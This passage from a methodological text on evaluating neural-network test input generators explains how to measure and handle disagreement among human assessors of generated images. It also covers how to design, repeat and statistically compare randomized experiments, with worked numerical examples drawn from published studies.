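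A majority vote among automated judges doesn't replace checking them against people. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), models and people compared 60 pairs of images to decide which image in each pair expressed a value more strongly. The models agreed with one another fairly well, with a kappa of 0.55, but the best of them reached only 0.30 with the human majority. The task was hard for people too, whose kappa with one another was also 0.30. But the models agreed partly because they all tended to avoid calling two images equal. People answered "About the same" for 30 pairs, while the model majority did so for only 5. Automated judges of test images might similarly tend to avoid calling an image unrecognizable, and a vote among them would not correct this.

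A judge can also be more accurate for one tool than for another. Across all the methods that Duan and colleagues compared, people accepted as few as 80.0% of the confirmed failures. Suppose a judge confirms 100 failures for tool A and 90 for tool B, but people accept 80% of A's and 94% of B's. Tool A then has 80 real failures and tool B about 85, so the ranking reverses. An evaluator comparing tools needs a human-labeled sample from each.

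## Measuring and handling disagreement between assessors

For 134 of the 500 SVHN images in Riccio and Tonella's study, one assessor called the image valid and the other called it invalid. DeepXplore's share of valid images on this dataset could range from 52% to 84%, depending on how an evaluator treats such images. The right treatment depends partly on why the assessors disagree.

### Where disagreement comes from

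Assessors may disagree because some are more careless, stricter or more knowledgeable than others, or because an image is ambiguous. The number of disagreements alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Suppose two assessors judge whether 100 images are valid. Both accept 88 and reject 2, and each rejects 5 that the other accepts. Two careless assessors who each reject 5% of valid images by mistake would disagree about this often, but a group of images that are hard to recognize could produce the same result. A difference in strictness is a less likely explanation, because the stricter assessor would then have made most of the rejections in the cases where they disagree.

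Evaluators can separate the causes with attention checks and repeated items, which are images that the same person judges twice.

| Cause | Attention checks | Repeated items | Disagreements between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless answers | The person fails some | Answers change even on easy images | Scattered over all images |
| Different thresholds | The person passes | Answers mostly stay the same | One person is nearly always stricter |
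| Different expertise | The person passes | Answers mostly stay the same | Concentrated on images that require special knowledge |
| Ambiguous images | The person passes | Answers change on difficult images | Many people split on the same images |

Repeated items also show how much agreement is possible, because two people who judge each image afresh can't be expected to agree with each other more often than with themselves. The assessors in the example agree on 90% of the images. If each also gives the same answer to only about 91% of repeated images, nearly all the disagreement comes from carelessness or ambiguity. If each gives the same answer to 99%, the disagreement comes from stable differences between them. The two showings should be far apart, since people who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are.

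A single attention check misses some careless assessors. Someone who clicks at random has a 9% chance of passing a check with 11 options, like those in Riccio and Tonella's digit surveys. With three options ("Yes", "No" and "Unsure"), the chance is 33%, and a second check reduces it to 11%.

Even experts can disagree often if they use different thresholds. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, asked two dermatologists which of 200 skin cancer images were real. Half came from a generative network. The first dermatologist judged 9% of these synthetic images to be real, and the second 46%. The published figures imply that the two disagreed on about 88 of the 200 images. The second dermatologist answered "real" and the first "synthetic" for about 72 of these, and the reverse was true for about 16. This imbalance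 points to different thresholds, although the two also differed in accuracy (71% and 62%).

Riccio and Tonella refer to domain experts in their definition of a valid input, but they recruited crowd workers. This hardly matters for digits, which nearly everyone can read, but it could matter a lot for medical scans. No published study seems to compare experts with crowd workers on images from test input generators. An evaluator who wants to use crowd workers for a specialized task can run a small pilot in which both groups judge the same images. The pilot needs several experts, because the dermatologists' answers show that a single expert is a poor standard.

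Ambiguity is easiest to see when many people judge each image. Mukherjee, Dubey and Paul (2025), in *RAISE*, collected at least 23 ratings for each of 600 images (480 generated and 120 photographs). The 47 participants rated how real the images looked from 0 to 100. After the researchers excluded three people with unreliable ratings, the remaining ratings were fairly consistent for images at the top and bottom of the scale but varied more for those in the middle. Part of this pattern is inevitable, because an average near 100 requires almost everyone to give a high rating, whereas an average of 50 can result from strong disagreement. An evaluator should therefore look at the spread of ratings for each image as well as the average.

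### Coefficients of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of images on which two assessors give the same answer. It can be high by chance if both people choose the same answer most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example with 100 images, observed agreement is (88 + 2) / 100 = 0.90. Each assessor calls 93 images valid and 7 invalid. If they gave these answers at random, they would both say "valid" with a probability of 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.865 and both say "invalid" with a probability of 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.005. Chance agreement is therefore 0.87, and

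kappa = (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.23

Kappa is low because nearly all the images are valid, which puts chance agreement at 0.87. The assessors' raw agreement of 0.90 is only 0.03 above that, out of a possible 0.13. If they had agreed that 45 images were valid and 45 invalid, and disagreed on the other 10, raw agreement would still be 0.90, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

Cohen's kappa fits studies in which the same two assessors judge every image. Fleiss' kappa is for larger groups and also works if different assessors judge different images, as long as every image receives the same number of answers. To calculate Fleiss' kappa, the evaluator first finds the share of pairs of assessors who agree on each image. If 8 of 11 assessors answer "Yes", 2 "No" and 1 "Unsure", 28 of the 55 pairs agree on "Yes" and 1 agrees on "No", so the share is 29/55 = 0.53. The average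 over all images is the observed agreement. To calculate chance agreement, the evaluator squares each answer's share of all answers in the study and adds up the squares.

Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of the three:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha allows missing answers and a different number of assessors per image, and it can account for how far apart two ratings are. With squared differences, a 4 and a 5 on a realism scale count as a disagreement of 1, while a 1 and a 5 count as 16. The basic forms of Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa treat both pairs as equally different. Alpha is therefore the best choice for realism ratings and for crowdsourced studies in which some participants drop out. For the 100 images, alpha is 0.24, almost the same as kappa.

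Riccio and Tonella used a different pair of assessors for each survey, so Fleiss' kappa fits their study better than Cohen's. They reported only raw agreement, but their counts are enough to calculate Fleiss' kappa.

| Images | Both "valid" | Both "invalid" | Split | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz, MNIST | 99 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | −0.005 |
| Sinvad, SVHN | 67 | 7 | 26 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
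| DeepJanus, SVHN | 46 | 30 | 24 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

The assessors of DLFuzz's digits agreed on 99 of 100 images, but their kappa indicated agreement no better than chance. For SVHN, raw agreement was similar for Sinvad's and DeepJanus's images, but the kappas were very different, mainly because DeepJanus produced more invalid images. Kappas are therefore hard to compare between studies with different shares of valid images, and so are the labels, such as "fair" or "substantial", that researchers attach to kappa ranges.

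An evaluator should report the counts themselves, raw agreement, a coefficient and the agreement for each answer:

agreement on an answer = 2 × images on which both give it / (2 × images on which both give it + images on which only one does)

In the example, agreement is 176/186 = 0.95 on "valid" and 4/14 = 0.29 on "invalid". The assessors' answers are good enough to estimate the overall share of valid images, but they would be a poor basis for training an automated validator, which has to learn which images are invalid.

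The coefficient also needs a measure of uncertainty. Lin and colleagues used this formula:

standard error of kappa = √(observed × (1 − observed) / (number of images × (1 − chance)²))

For the 100 images, the standard error is 0.23, as large as kappa, so the data are consistent with anything from agreement no better than chance to fairly good agreement.

### What to do with disputed images

Discarding disputed images, as Riccio and Tonella did, can introduce a large bias. The assessors disagreed on 10 of Sinvad's 20 ImageNet images and considered 6 of the other 10 valid, so the published share of valid images is 60%. The share among all 20 would be 30% (6/20) if every disputed image were invalid and 80% (16/20) if every one were valid.

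| Treatment | Share valid, 100-image example | Share valid, Sinvad on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Discard disputed images | 98% | 60% |
| Count them as invalid | 88% | 30% |
| Count them as valid | 98% | 80% |
| Use the share of all answers that are "valid" | 93% | 55% |

Even the range from 30% to 80% holds only if the assessors were right whenever they agreed. They gave 22 "valid" and 18 "invalid" answers to Sinvad's 20 images. If they had assigned these answers at random, on average they would have agreed on "valid" for about 6 images, agreed on "invalid" for about 4 and split on about 10, which matches the actual counts. Twenty images are too few to prove that the assessors were guessing, but a tester can learn very little from the 60%.

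Discarding disputed images is also hard to reconcile with the definition of validity, which requires that a person can label the image confidently. Disagreement between two attentive people about whether an image shows anything from the task is evidence against its validity. Discarding the image removes this evidence and makes tools that produce many ambiguous images look better. Maryam and colleagues in effect counted disputed images as invalid, which gives a cautious estimate. However, their table of results doesn't separate disputed images from those that both assessors rejected, so readers can't calculate the upper limit.

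Asking a third assessor about the disputed images adds little work. For Riccio and Tonella's 500 SVHN images, it would have taken 134 answers on top of the original 1,000. This works well if most disagreements come from careless answers, because a careful third assessor will usually correct the mistake. If an image is ambiguous, the third answer is close to random and makes the result look more certain than it is. The third assessor also doesn't check the images on which the first two agreed by mistake.

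If every image has an odd number of assessors, a majority vote always labels it "valid" or "invalid", but it treats a vote of 6 to 5 the same as 11 to 0. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) object in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that combining answers this way erases disagreement that may reflect real differences in how people see an item. The result also depends on the number of assessors. If each person has a 60% chance of accepting an image, a majority of 3 accepts it 65% of the time and a majority of 11 accepts it 75% of the time. Two studies of equally ambiguous images could therefore report different shares of valid images only because one recruited more assessors per image.

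An "Unsure" option means assessors don't have to guess, but some people use it more readily than others. The evaluator also has to decide how to count "Unsure" answers. Excluding them has the same drawback as discarding disputed images.

Keeping all the answers preserves the most information. The evaluator can report the average share of "valid" answers and the number of images on which assessors disagreed. If the analysis requires a yes-or-no decision for each image, a rule such as "at least 80% of assessors call it valid" fits the definition better than a simple majority, because it requires a large majority to recognize the image. If there are only two assessors and all answers are kept, a disputed image counts as half valid. Compared with discarding disputed images, this lowers DLFuzz's share of valid images for SVHN from 96% to 83.5% and DeepXplore's from 77% to 68%. The ranking of the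 five tools by validity is the same under both methods.

### Assessors and images as samples

Evaluators usually want to know how people in general would judge all the images a tool could produce. The people and images in a study are only samples, and a different sample of either could change the result.

*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) describes the same problem in psychology. A researcher who shows participants faces from two groups might average each participant's responses to each group and then compare the averages. This analysis accounts for variation between participants but not between faces, so it too often finds differences that disappear with new faces.

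Adding participants makes this error worse. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, simulated brain-imaging experiments with moderate differences between stimuli, such as pictures or words. Including these differences in the model reduced the standardized effect by 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. In the second case, the usual analysis had overstated the effect about threefold. Adding participants makes the estimate of the response to the chosen stimuli more precise, but it provides no information about other stimuli.

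A mixed-effects model treats both people and images as samples. For yes-or-no answers about two tools, it can take this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + tool effect + assessor effect + image effect

Here, p is the probability that a given assessor calls a given image valid. The assessor and image effects are random effects, which the model treats as draws from bell curves centered on zero, whose widths it estimates. Suppose the baseline is 2 and the tool effect is 0. An average assessor then accepts an average image with a probability of 0.88. For a strict assessor with an effect of −1 and a difficult image with an effect of −1.5, the sum is −0.5 and the probability is 0.38.

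If assessors or images vary widely, the model gives a less certain estimate of the difference between the tools. When the same assessors judge both tools, the model should also allow the tool effect to differ between them, because some assessors may be especially strict about the kind of damage that one tool causes. The data file needs a separate row for each answer, with the tool, the assessor and the image, because averages per tool or per assessor are not enough to fit this model.

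The effect of the sample sizes is easiest to calculate for realism ratings of a single tool. If every assessor rates every image, the standard error of the average rating is

√(assessor variance / assessors + image variance / images + leftover variance / answers)

Suppose ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 have a variance of 0.25 between assessors and 0.64 between images, with a leftover variance of 0.81.

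| Images | Assessors | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 10, each rating every image twice | 400 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 40 | 800 | 0.20 |
| 80 | 10 | 800 | 0.18 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 0.17 |

Asking the same people twice barely lowers the standard error, because it reduces only the leftover term. With 20 images, even an unlimited number of assessors could not bring the standard error below 0.18. Treating the 200 answers in the first row as independent would give a standard error of 0.09, which is far too small.

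Evaluators can also give each assessor different images. In a crowdsourced study, this adds both people and images without requiring anyone to answer more questions. If no two people see the same image, the usual analysis by participant is correct, as Westfall and colleagues point out, but the study can't measure agreement. Collecting two or three answers per image is a reasonable compromise. *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments* describes how to calculate the chance of detecting a difference when both people and stimuli vary, which evaluators can use to plan how many people and images to include.

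Pandita and colleagues measured what happens when an analysis ignores that the same people judge many items. They used 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety and simulated comparisons between a good model and a slightly worse one. With 5,000 answers, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.045 when the simulation kept track of who had given each answer and 0.019 when it didn't. For a dataset of social media comments, keeping track of the groups of people who had rated the same comments raised the number of answers needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

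They nevertheless recommend more answers per item, often far more than the usual three to five, partly because several of their measures compare the full distribution of answers to each item, which a few answers can't reveal. For accuracy based on the most common answer, one answer per comment was enough in the social media dataset. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether language models can serve as judges, found that the verdicts were stable with about 100 items and three answers for each. An evaluator estimating what share of a tool's images people recognize is therefore usually better off adding images than adding answers per image. Many answers per image are worthwhile if the disagreement itself is of interest, as it may be for realism.

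No statistical model can correct a biased selection of images. According to the statistics blog Data Colada, papers on this topic say little about how to choose stimuli and tend to treat any set as a representative sample. If an evaluator picks the most striking failures by hand, or if all the images started as images of the digit 5, random effects won't make the result apply to the tool's other images.

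### The human evaluation of HyNeA

Weissl and colleagues compared their generator HyNeA with Mimicry and GIFTbench in two surveys. Each survey contained ten images from HyNeA, ten from Mimicry, two from GIFTbench and one attention check. After the checks, 11 usable responses remained for one survey and 9 for the other, giving 200 answers each for HyNeA and Mimicry and 40 for GIFTbench. The answers in the table were reconstructed from the published averages, standard deviations and shares of "Unsure" answers. They match those figures exactly if each "Unsure" counted as half a "Yes".

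| Tool | Images | Yes, the class is present | Unsure | No | Published label preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 20 | 155 | 5 (2.5%) | 40 | 0.787 |
| Mimicry | 20 | 50 | 15 (7.5%) | 135 | 0.287 |
| GIFTbench | 4 | 17 | 3 (7.5%) | 20 | 0.463 |

Handling "Unsure" answers differently changes the results little here. Counting only "Yes" answers gives 77.5%, 25% and 42.5%, and excluding "Unsure" answers gives 79%, 27% and 46%.

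Weissl and colleagues use the share of "Unsure" answers as an ambiguity score and interpret HyNeA's low score as a sign that its images are easier to judge. But Fleiss' kappa was 0.336. If this kappa is for the question about the class, about 64% of pairs of assessors agreed, compared with 45% expected by chance. "Yes" and "No" were almost equally common overall, so a lack of invalid images can't explain the low kappa, although it could for DLFuzz's digits. Assessors often disagreed but rarely answered "Unsure", which suggests that the ambiguity scores understate how ambiguous the images were.

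HyNeA's advantage in label preservation was statistically significant against both Mimicry (p = 0.00001) and GIFTbench (p = 0.009). These p-values come from a signed-rank test, which compares pairs of values. Using images as the sample would give only four pairs for GIFTbench, and with four pairs the p-value can't fall below 0.06, so that comparison must have used people or individual answers as the sample. It therefore doesn't show that the difference would hold for other images from GIFTbench.

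A cautious calculation counts each image once, as if everyone who saw it had given the same answer. The difference between HyNeA and Mimicry is then 50 percentage points with a standard error of about 14, which is still convincing. For GIFTbench, the difference is 32 points with a standard error of about 26, so it could easily be due to the choice of images. The 200 answers about HyNeA could have covered 50 images if each image had received four answers instead of about ten.

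## Repeating experiments that involve randomness

A test input generator may find 120 failures in one run and 90 in the next with the same settings and the same network, so one run per tool can't show which tool is better. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) describes two systems for recognizing names in text that had published scores of 90.94% and 91.21%. When other researchers reran both with many seeds, the system with the lower published score did better.

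Many experiments still rely on single runs. *Pitfalls in Experiments with DNN4SE* (Vegas and Elbaum, 2023) examined 194 experiments that applied neural networks to software engineering tasks. None controlled for randomness in training, for example by training the network several times, and 56% drew their conclusions from single observations. The review excluded papers on testing neural networks, so it describes a neighboring field. *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms* (Arcuri and Briand, 2011) found the same weakness in earlier software engineering research, where half of the 16 papers it identified from 2009 that used randomized algorithms relied on a single run.

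### Where chance enters

Many training programs start from random weights, present the data in random order, and also alter images at random or switch off random neurons. The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same seed, so fixing the seed fixes all of these choices.

Graphics processors add variation that the seed doesn't control. They carry out many calculations at once, and the order in which they add up the results can change from run to run. The order matters because computers round each sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Ravi, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Software*, list this rounding among the reasons researchers fail to reproduce results. The differences can grow during training. Coakley and Gundersen cite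 experiments in which hardware and software factors alone changed a network's overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and its accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%. Some software libraries, including PyTorch, can avoid nondeterministic calculations, but only within limits. According to PyTorch's documentation, *Reproducibility* (2026), identical seeds don't guarantee identical results across versions or platforms, or between ordinary and graphics processors.

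Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model should always choose the most probable token. In practice, rounding and the way a server groups requests can still change the output. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had a model try to fix the same software bug twice at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical in both runs. The first run then continued with "Let me search" and the second with "Let me check". In the first run, the model put its correction in the wrong place and failed, while in the second it solved the task.

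| Source of chance | Does a fixed seed control it? | What the evaluator has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights, data order, random alterations during training | Yes, with the same software and hardware | Training |
| Rounding on graphics processors | No | Training |
| The tool's own search | Yes, unless the search stops after a fixed time, since a busy computer gets less done | The search |
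| Sampled outputs of a language model | Only partly | The request to the model |

A simulator can add its own variation. A fixed seed, even when it works perfectly, only makes a result repeatable. If tool A happens to do well with seed 42, it will do equally well each time someone reruns seed 42, so the evaluator needs to use many seeds and should publish them.

### One trained network or many

Running a generator 30 times on one trained network shows how much its search varies. It says nothing about other trainings of that network, because all 30 runs share the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses. If each search has its own seed, the standard error of the average failure count is

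standard error = √(variance between trainings / networks + variance between searches / total searches)

Suppose the count has a standard deviation of 30 between trainings and 10 between searches on the same network, and the evaluator can run at most 30 searches.

| Trained networks | Searches per network | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30.1 |
| 5 | 6 | 13.5 |
| 30 | 1 | 5.8 |

In the first row, the evaluator sees only the variation between searches and would calculate a standard error of 10/√30 = 1.8, which is far too small. The last row requires 30 trainings, which may take more computation than the searches. But supporting a claim about a kind of network, rather than one particular copy, requires several trainings, which is why *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* used 100 newly trained models. If the claim concerns a single network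 that a company already uses, repeating the search on that network is enough.

Repeating an experiment with only the starting weights changed misses much of the variation in results. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time on five tasks, using 200 seeds for each source within training. Drawing a different sample of training data caused the most variance. Starting weights generally caused less than half as much. Data order and the search for good training settings each caused about as much variance as starting weights.

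These contributions overlap, so their sum isn't the total variance. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend randomizing as many sources of variance as possible in every run. Ideally, the evaluator would also repeat the search for training settings each time, but this takes a lot of computation. A procedure that doesn't repeat the search came closer to this ideal when it randomized more of the other sources, and it used 51 times less computation than the ideal.

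### How many runs are enough?

The number of runs depends on how much results vary and how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect:

n = 2(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)²σ²/δ²

Here, n is the number of runs per tool, σ the standard deviation between runs and δ the difference to detect. The significance level α is the accepted risk of a false alarm, and the power 1 − β is the probability of detecting a real difference of size δ. For a 5% level and 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, which add up to 2.8. With a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 2 × 2.8² × 1.5² / 2² = 8.8 runs, rounded up to 9. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

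The 1.5 points come from Bjarnason and colleagues, who studied programming agents, which are language models that use software tools to fix real bugs. They tested 12 configurations ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The standard deviation of the share of solved tasks across runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a single run could easily make an agent look 2 points better than an equally good one. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't lower the standard deviation in any of the six comparisons. Their table of required runs for a 5% significance level and 80% power follows from the formula.

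| Difference to detect | Standard deviation 0.7 | Standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The small run counts in this table are too low because the formula assumes that the evaluator already knows σ. Usually, the evaluator has to estimate it from the same few runs. With two runs per tool, a standard deviation of 0.7 and a 2-point difference, an ordinary t-test has a power of only about 36%. At nine runs per tool, the problem is minor, and one extra run per tool makes up for it.

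An evaluator can estimate σ from a pilot, but a small pilot gives only a rough estimate. With five runs, the 95% confidence interval for σ extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value. The number of runs needed is proportional to σ², so if σ is really twice the estimate, the experiment needs four times as many runs as planned.

Results on individual test images can be used to estimate how much a classifier's accuracy varies between training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that when a network is trained repeatedly, its errors on different images are approximately independent. If each image has a probability p of being misclassified after a new training run, the variance of the number of errors is approximately the sum of p(1 − p) over all images. Images that every network classifies correctly, or that every network misclassifies,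 add nothing to this sum. If 100 images each have a 50% chance of an error and the outcome for all other images is constant, the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.25) = 5 errors, regardless of the size of the test set.

Arcuri and Briand recommend at least 1,000 runs where possible and note that the popular rule of 30 comes from behavioral science. Their advice suits fast algorithms. A generator that takes an hour per run would need about 42 days for 1,000 runs on one machine, not counting retraining. For slow tools, the formula is a better guide, and the evaluator should report the total computing time so readers can judge whether more runs were feasible.

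### How results spread across trainings

The formula also assumes that results roughly follow a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. Coakley and Gundersen tested this assumption in 186 experiments, each of which trained a network 100 times with different seeds. Some networks classified images and others forecast time series, such as road traffic or weather.

| | Image classification | Forecasting |
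|---|---|---|
| Distributions examined | 28 | 94 |
| Significantly non-normal | 12 | 59 |
| Strongly non-normal | 2 | 37 |
| Unusually bad trainings per 100 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

A normal distribution would produce about 0.5 unusually bad trainings per 100 by the same definition. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide for image classifiers but a weaker one for forecasting. It also concerns averages, and someone concerned about the worst case needs many more runs. If 2.8% of trainings turn out unusually badly, five trainings have only a 13% chance of including one. Programming agents seem closer to the image classifiers. In 11 of Bjarnason and colleagues' 12 configurations, the results didn't depart significantly from a normal distribution, although ten runs would reveal only large departures.

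Shortening the training to fit in more runs can make the results vary more from run to run. Coakley and Gundersen trained ResNet20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. After ten passes through the data, its accuracy averaged 75.94%, and the best and worst of 100 networks differed by 11.04 points. After 200 passes, the average was 91.19% and the gap was 1.18 points. For a small vision transformer, which classifies images with a different architecture, the gap shrank from 3.29 to 1.31 points.

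Larger networks were not consistently more stable than smaller ones, so an evaluator has to measure σ for each subject. Variation elsewhere is likely to be higher than these figures, because the experiments used fixed software and hardware and deterministic calculations.

### Comparing two sets of runs

The Mann-Whitney test compares two sets of results by their ranks, so a single extreme run has limited influence. Suppose tool A finds 12, 14, 15, 17 and 20 faults in five runs, and tool B finds 10, 11, 13, 14 and 16. The evaluator sorts all ten results and gives the lowest a rank of 1. The two 14s share ranks 5 and 6, so each gets 5.5. Tool A's ranks are 3, 5.5, 7, 9 and 10, which add up to 34.5.

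The Vargha-Delaney effect size uses the same rank sum:

effect size = (rank sum of A / runs of A − (runs of A + 1) / 2) / runs of B

For this example, it is (34.5/5 − 3) / 5 = 0.78. Comparing each of tool A's runs with each of B's gives the same number. A does better in 19 of the 25 pairs and ties in one, which counts as half, so the result is 19.5/25 = 0.78. A value of 0.5 means neither tool tends to do better.

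If the tools were equally good, all 252 ways to divide these ten results into two groups of five would be equally likely. In 44 of them, the rank sums are at least this far apart, so the p-value is 44/252 = 0.17, above 0.05. This doesn't show that the tools are equally good, because five runs per tool can only detect very large differences. Without ties, tool A would have to win at least 23 of the 25 pairs for the difference to be significant. With three runs per tool, the p-value would be 0.10 even if tool A won every pair.

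To plan for a given effect size, the evaluator can use an approximation:

runs per tool ≈ (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / (6 × (effect size − 0.5)²)

If the true effect size is 0.78, a study with 80% power needs about 17 runs per tool.

A t-test compares averages instead, and Arcuri and Briand warn that the two tests can favor different tools. Suppose random testing needs 10, 30, 50, 70 and 340 tests to find a first failure in five runs, and another tool needs 80, 83, 85, 87 and 90. The other tool has the lower average, 85 compared with 100, but random testing is faster in 80% of the pairs. With enough runs in these proportions, both statistical tests would give significant results, but in favor of different tools. The average matters more to someone who will run the tool hundreds of times, because it determines the total number of tests, while the ranks are more relevant to someone who will run it once.

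With thousands of runs, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, so Arcuri and Briand ask researchers always to report an effect size. The Vargha-Delaney effect size measures how often one tool beats another, but not by how much. Finding 12 faults instead of 11 counts the same as finding 12 instead of 1, so readers also need the medians or averages.

### Correcting for many comparisons

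An evaluation of five tools involves 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 comparisons between pairs. If all the tools were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level α by the number of comparisons. The Holm correction gives the same protection against false positives but misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with α divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with α divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. With α = 0.05 and p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, the Bonferroni limit is 0.05/3 ≈ 0.017 for every comparison, so only the first is significant. The Holm limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three are significant.

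Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a conclusion. Coakley and Gundersen found more non-normal distributions among all 122 than chance would explain (p = 0.042). The Holm correction raised the p-value to 0.084, and only the result for forecasting remained significant.

Corrections also increase the number of runs a study needs. With five runs per tool, the smallest possible p-value of a Mann-Whitney test without ties is 2/252 = 0.008, so no difference could be significant after a Bonferroni correction for seven or more comparisons.

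Arcuri and Briand advise against the Bonferroni correction. If two comparisons both have a p-value of 0.04, neither is significant after the correction, and a researcher may be tempted to publish only one of them without correcting it. They also argue that a tester has to choose some tool anyway, and that the best estimate is still useful when it isn't significant. That is a good argument for someone choosing a tool, but a paper that highlights its one significant result out of ten still misleads readers. Publishing every p-value and effect size helps testers choose a tool and lets readers apply a correction themselves.

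### Pairing runs by seed

If two tools run on the same trained networks, some of the variation affects both of them equally. On a network that happens to be weak, both will find many failures. Comparing the tools within each network removes this shared variation. When both tools vary equally, the number of runs becomes

n = 2(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)²σ²(1 − ρ)/δ²

where ρ is the correlation between the two tools' results across networks. With a correlation of 0.75, the 36 runs needed to detect a 1-point difference fall to 9.

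Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the gain from pairing in a simulated economy of 100 households, where a learning program set taxes with or without a universal basic income. Each version ran with the same 22 seeds, and the correlations between paired results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For one of the program's goals, basic income lowered wealth inequality by an estimated 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. With pairing, the 95% confidence interval for this reduction was 0.027 to 0.052. Treating the same runs as independent gave an interval from a reduction of 0.097 to an increase of 0.018, which leaves even the direction of the effect uncertain.

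The two versions in this simulation differed by a single policy, which helps explain the high correlations. Two testing tools usually have less in common. Giving both the same seed does little to correlate their results if one uses its first random number to choose an image and the other uses it to choose a neuron. Each pair of runs should share something that affects both results, such as the trained network and the starting images.

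If the correlation between paired results is close to zero, pairing brings no benefit, and a negative correlation makes the comparison less precise. Paired results also need a paired test, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With only five pairs, its two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.06, so the evaluator needs at least six to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

### Inputs from one run are not independent

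A generator can produce hundreds of failing inputs in one run, but these are often not separate observations, because many generators create new inputs by altering earlier ones. For example, if a run starts in a region where a small change turns a 5 into a 6, a large share of its images may have the wrong label for the same reason.

The intraclass correlation measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between runs. If every run has the same number of inputs, the equivalent number of independent inputs is

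effective number = total inputs / (1 + (inputs per run − 1) × intraclass correlation)

Ten runs of 100 inputs with an intraclass correlation of 0.2 are worth 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) = 48 independent inputs.

| Runs | Inputs per run | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 10 | 100 | 48 |
| 100 | 10 | 357 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

Longer runs hardly help. With ten runs and this correlation, even an unlimited number of inputs would be worth only 50.

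Ignoring the clusters can make a chance difference look statistically significant. Suppose 45% of tool A's 1,000 inputs and 40% of tool B's 1,000 inputs are valid failures. If the inputs are treated as independent, the difference has a p-value of about 0.02. With an effective sample size of 48 per tool, it is about 0.6. The simplest solution is to calculate one number per run, such as the share of valid failures, and compare those numbers between tools.

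### When further runs stop helping

More runs reduce the uncertainty due to chance in the runs but not the uncertainty due to the choice of test items. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separated the two in a study that they first published in June 2026 and have since revised. They gave 99 programming problems to 16 language models, with two prompts and five runs for each. The variance of a model's score is

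variance = (variance between problems + variance within problems / runs) / problems

Repetition shrinks only the second term. The most it can do is divide the variance of a single-run score by

ceiling = 1 + variance within problems / variance between problems

For the median model, unlimited runs per problem instead of one would reduce the variance by a factor of 1.34, which would narrow the confidence interval by only 14%. This ceiling ranged from 1.05 to 1.71 across models. Five runs per problem reduce the variance by about 20%, whereas doubling the number of problems halves it. Repetition helps so little because about 80% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs.

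The runs were also clustered, with a median intraclass correlation of 0.74, so treating all 495 runs of a model as independent made confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to tell apart.

This is consistent with the 36 runs in Bjarnason and colleagues' table, because those runs show which agent is better on the same 500 tasks, while Zhou and colleagues ask how well a score generalizes to new problems. Repetition can remove nearly all the uncertainty if an evaluator cares only about a fixed set of items.

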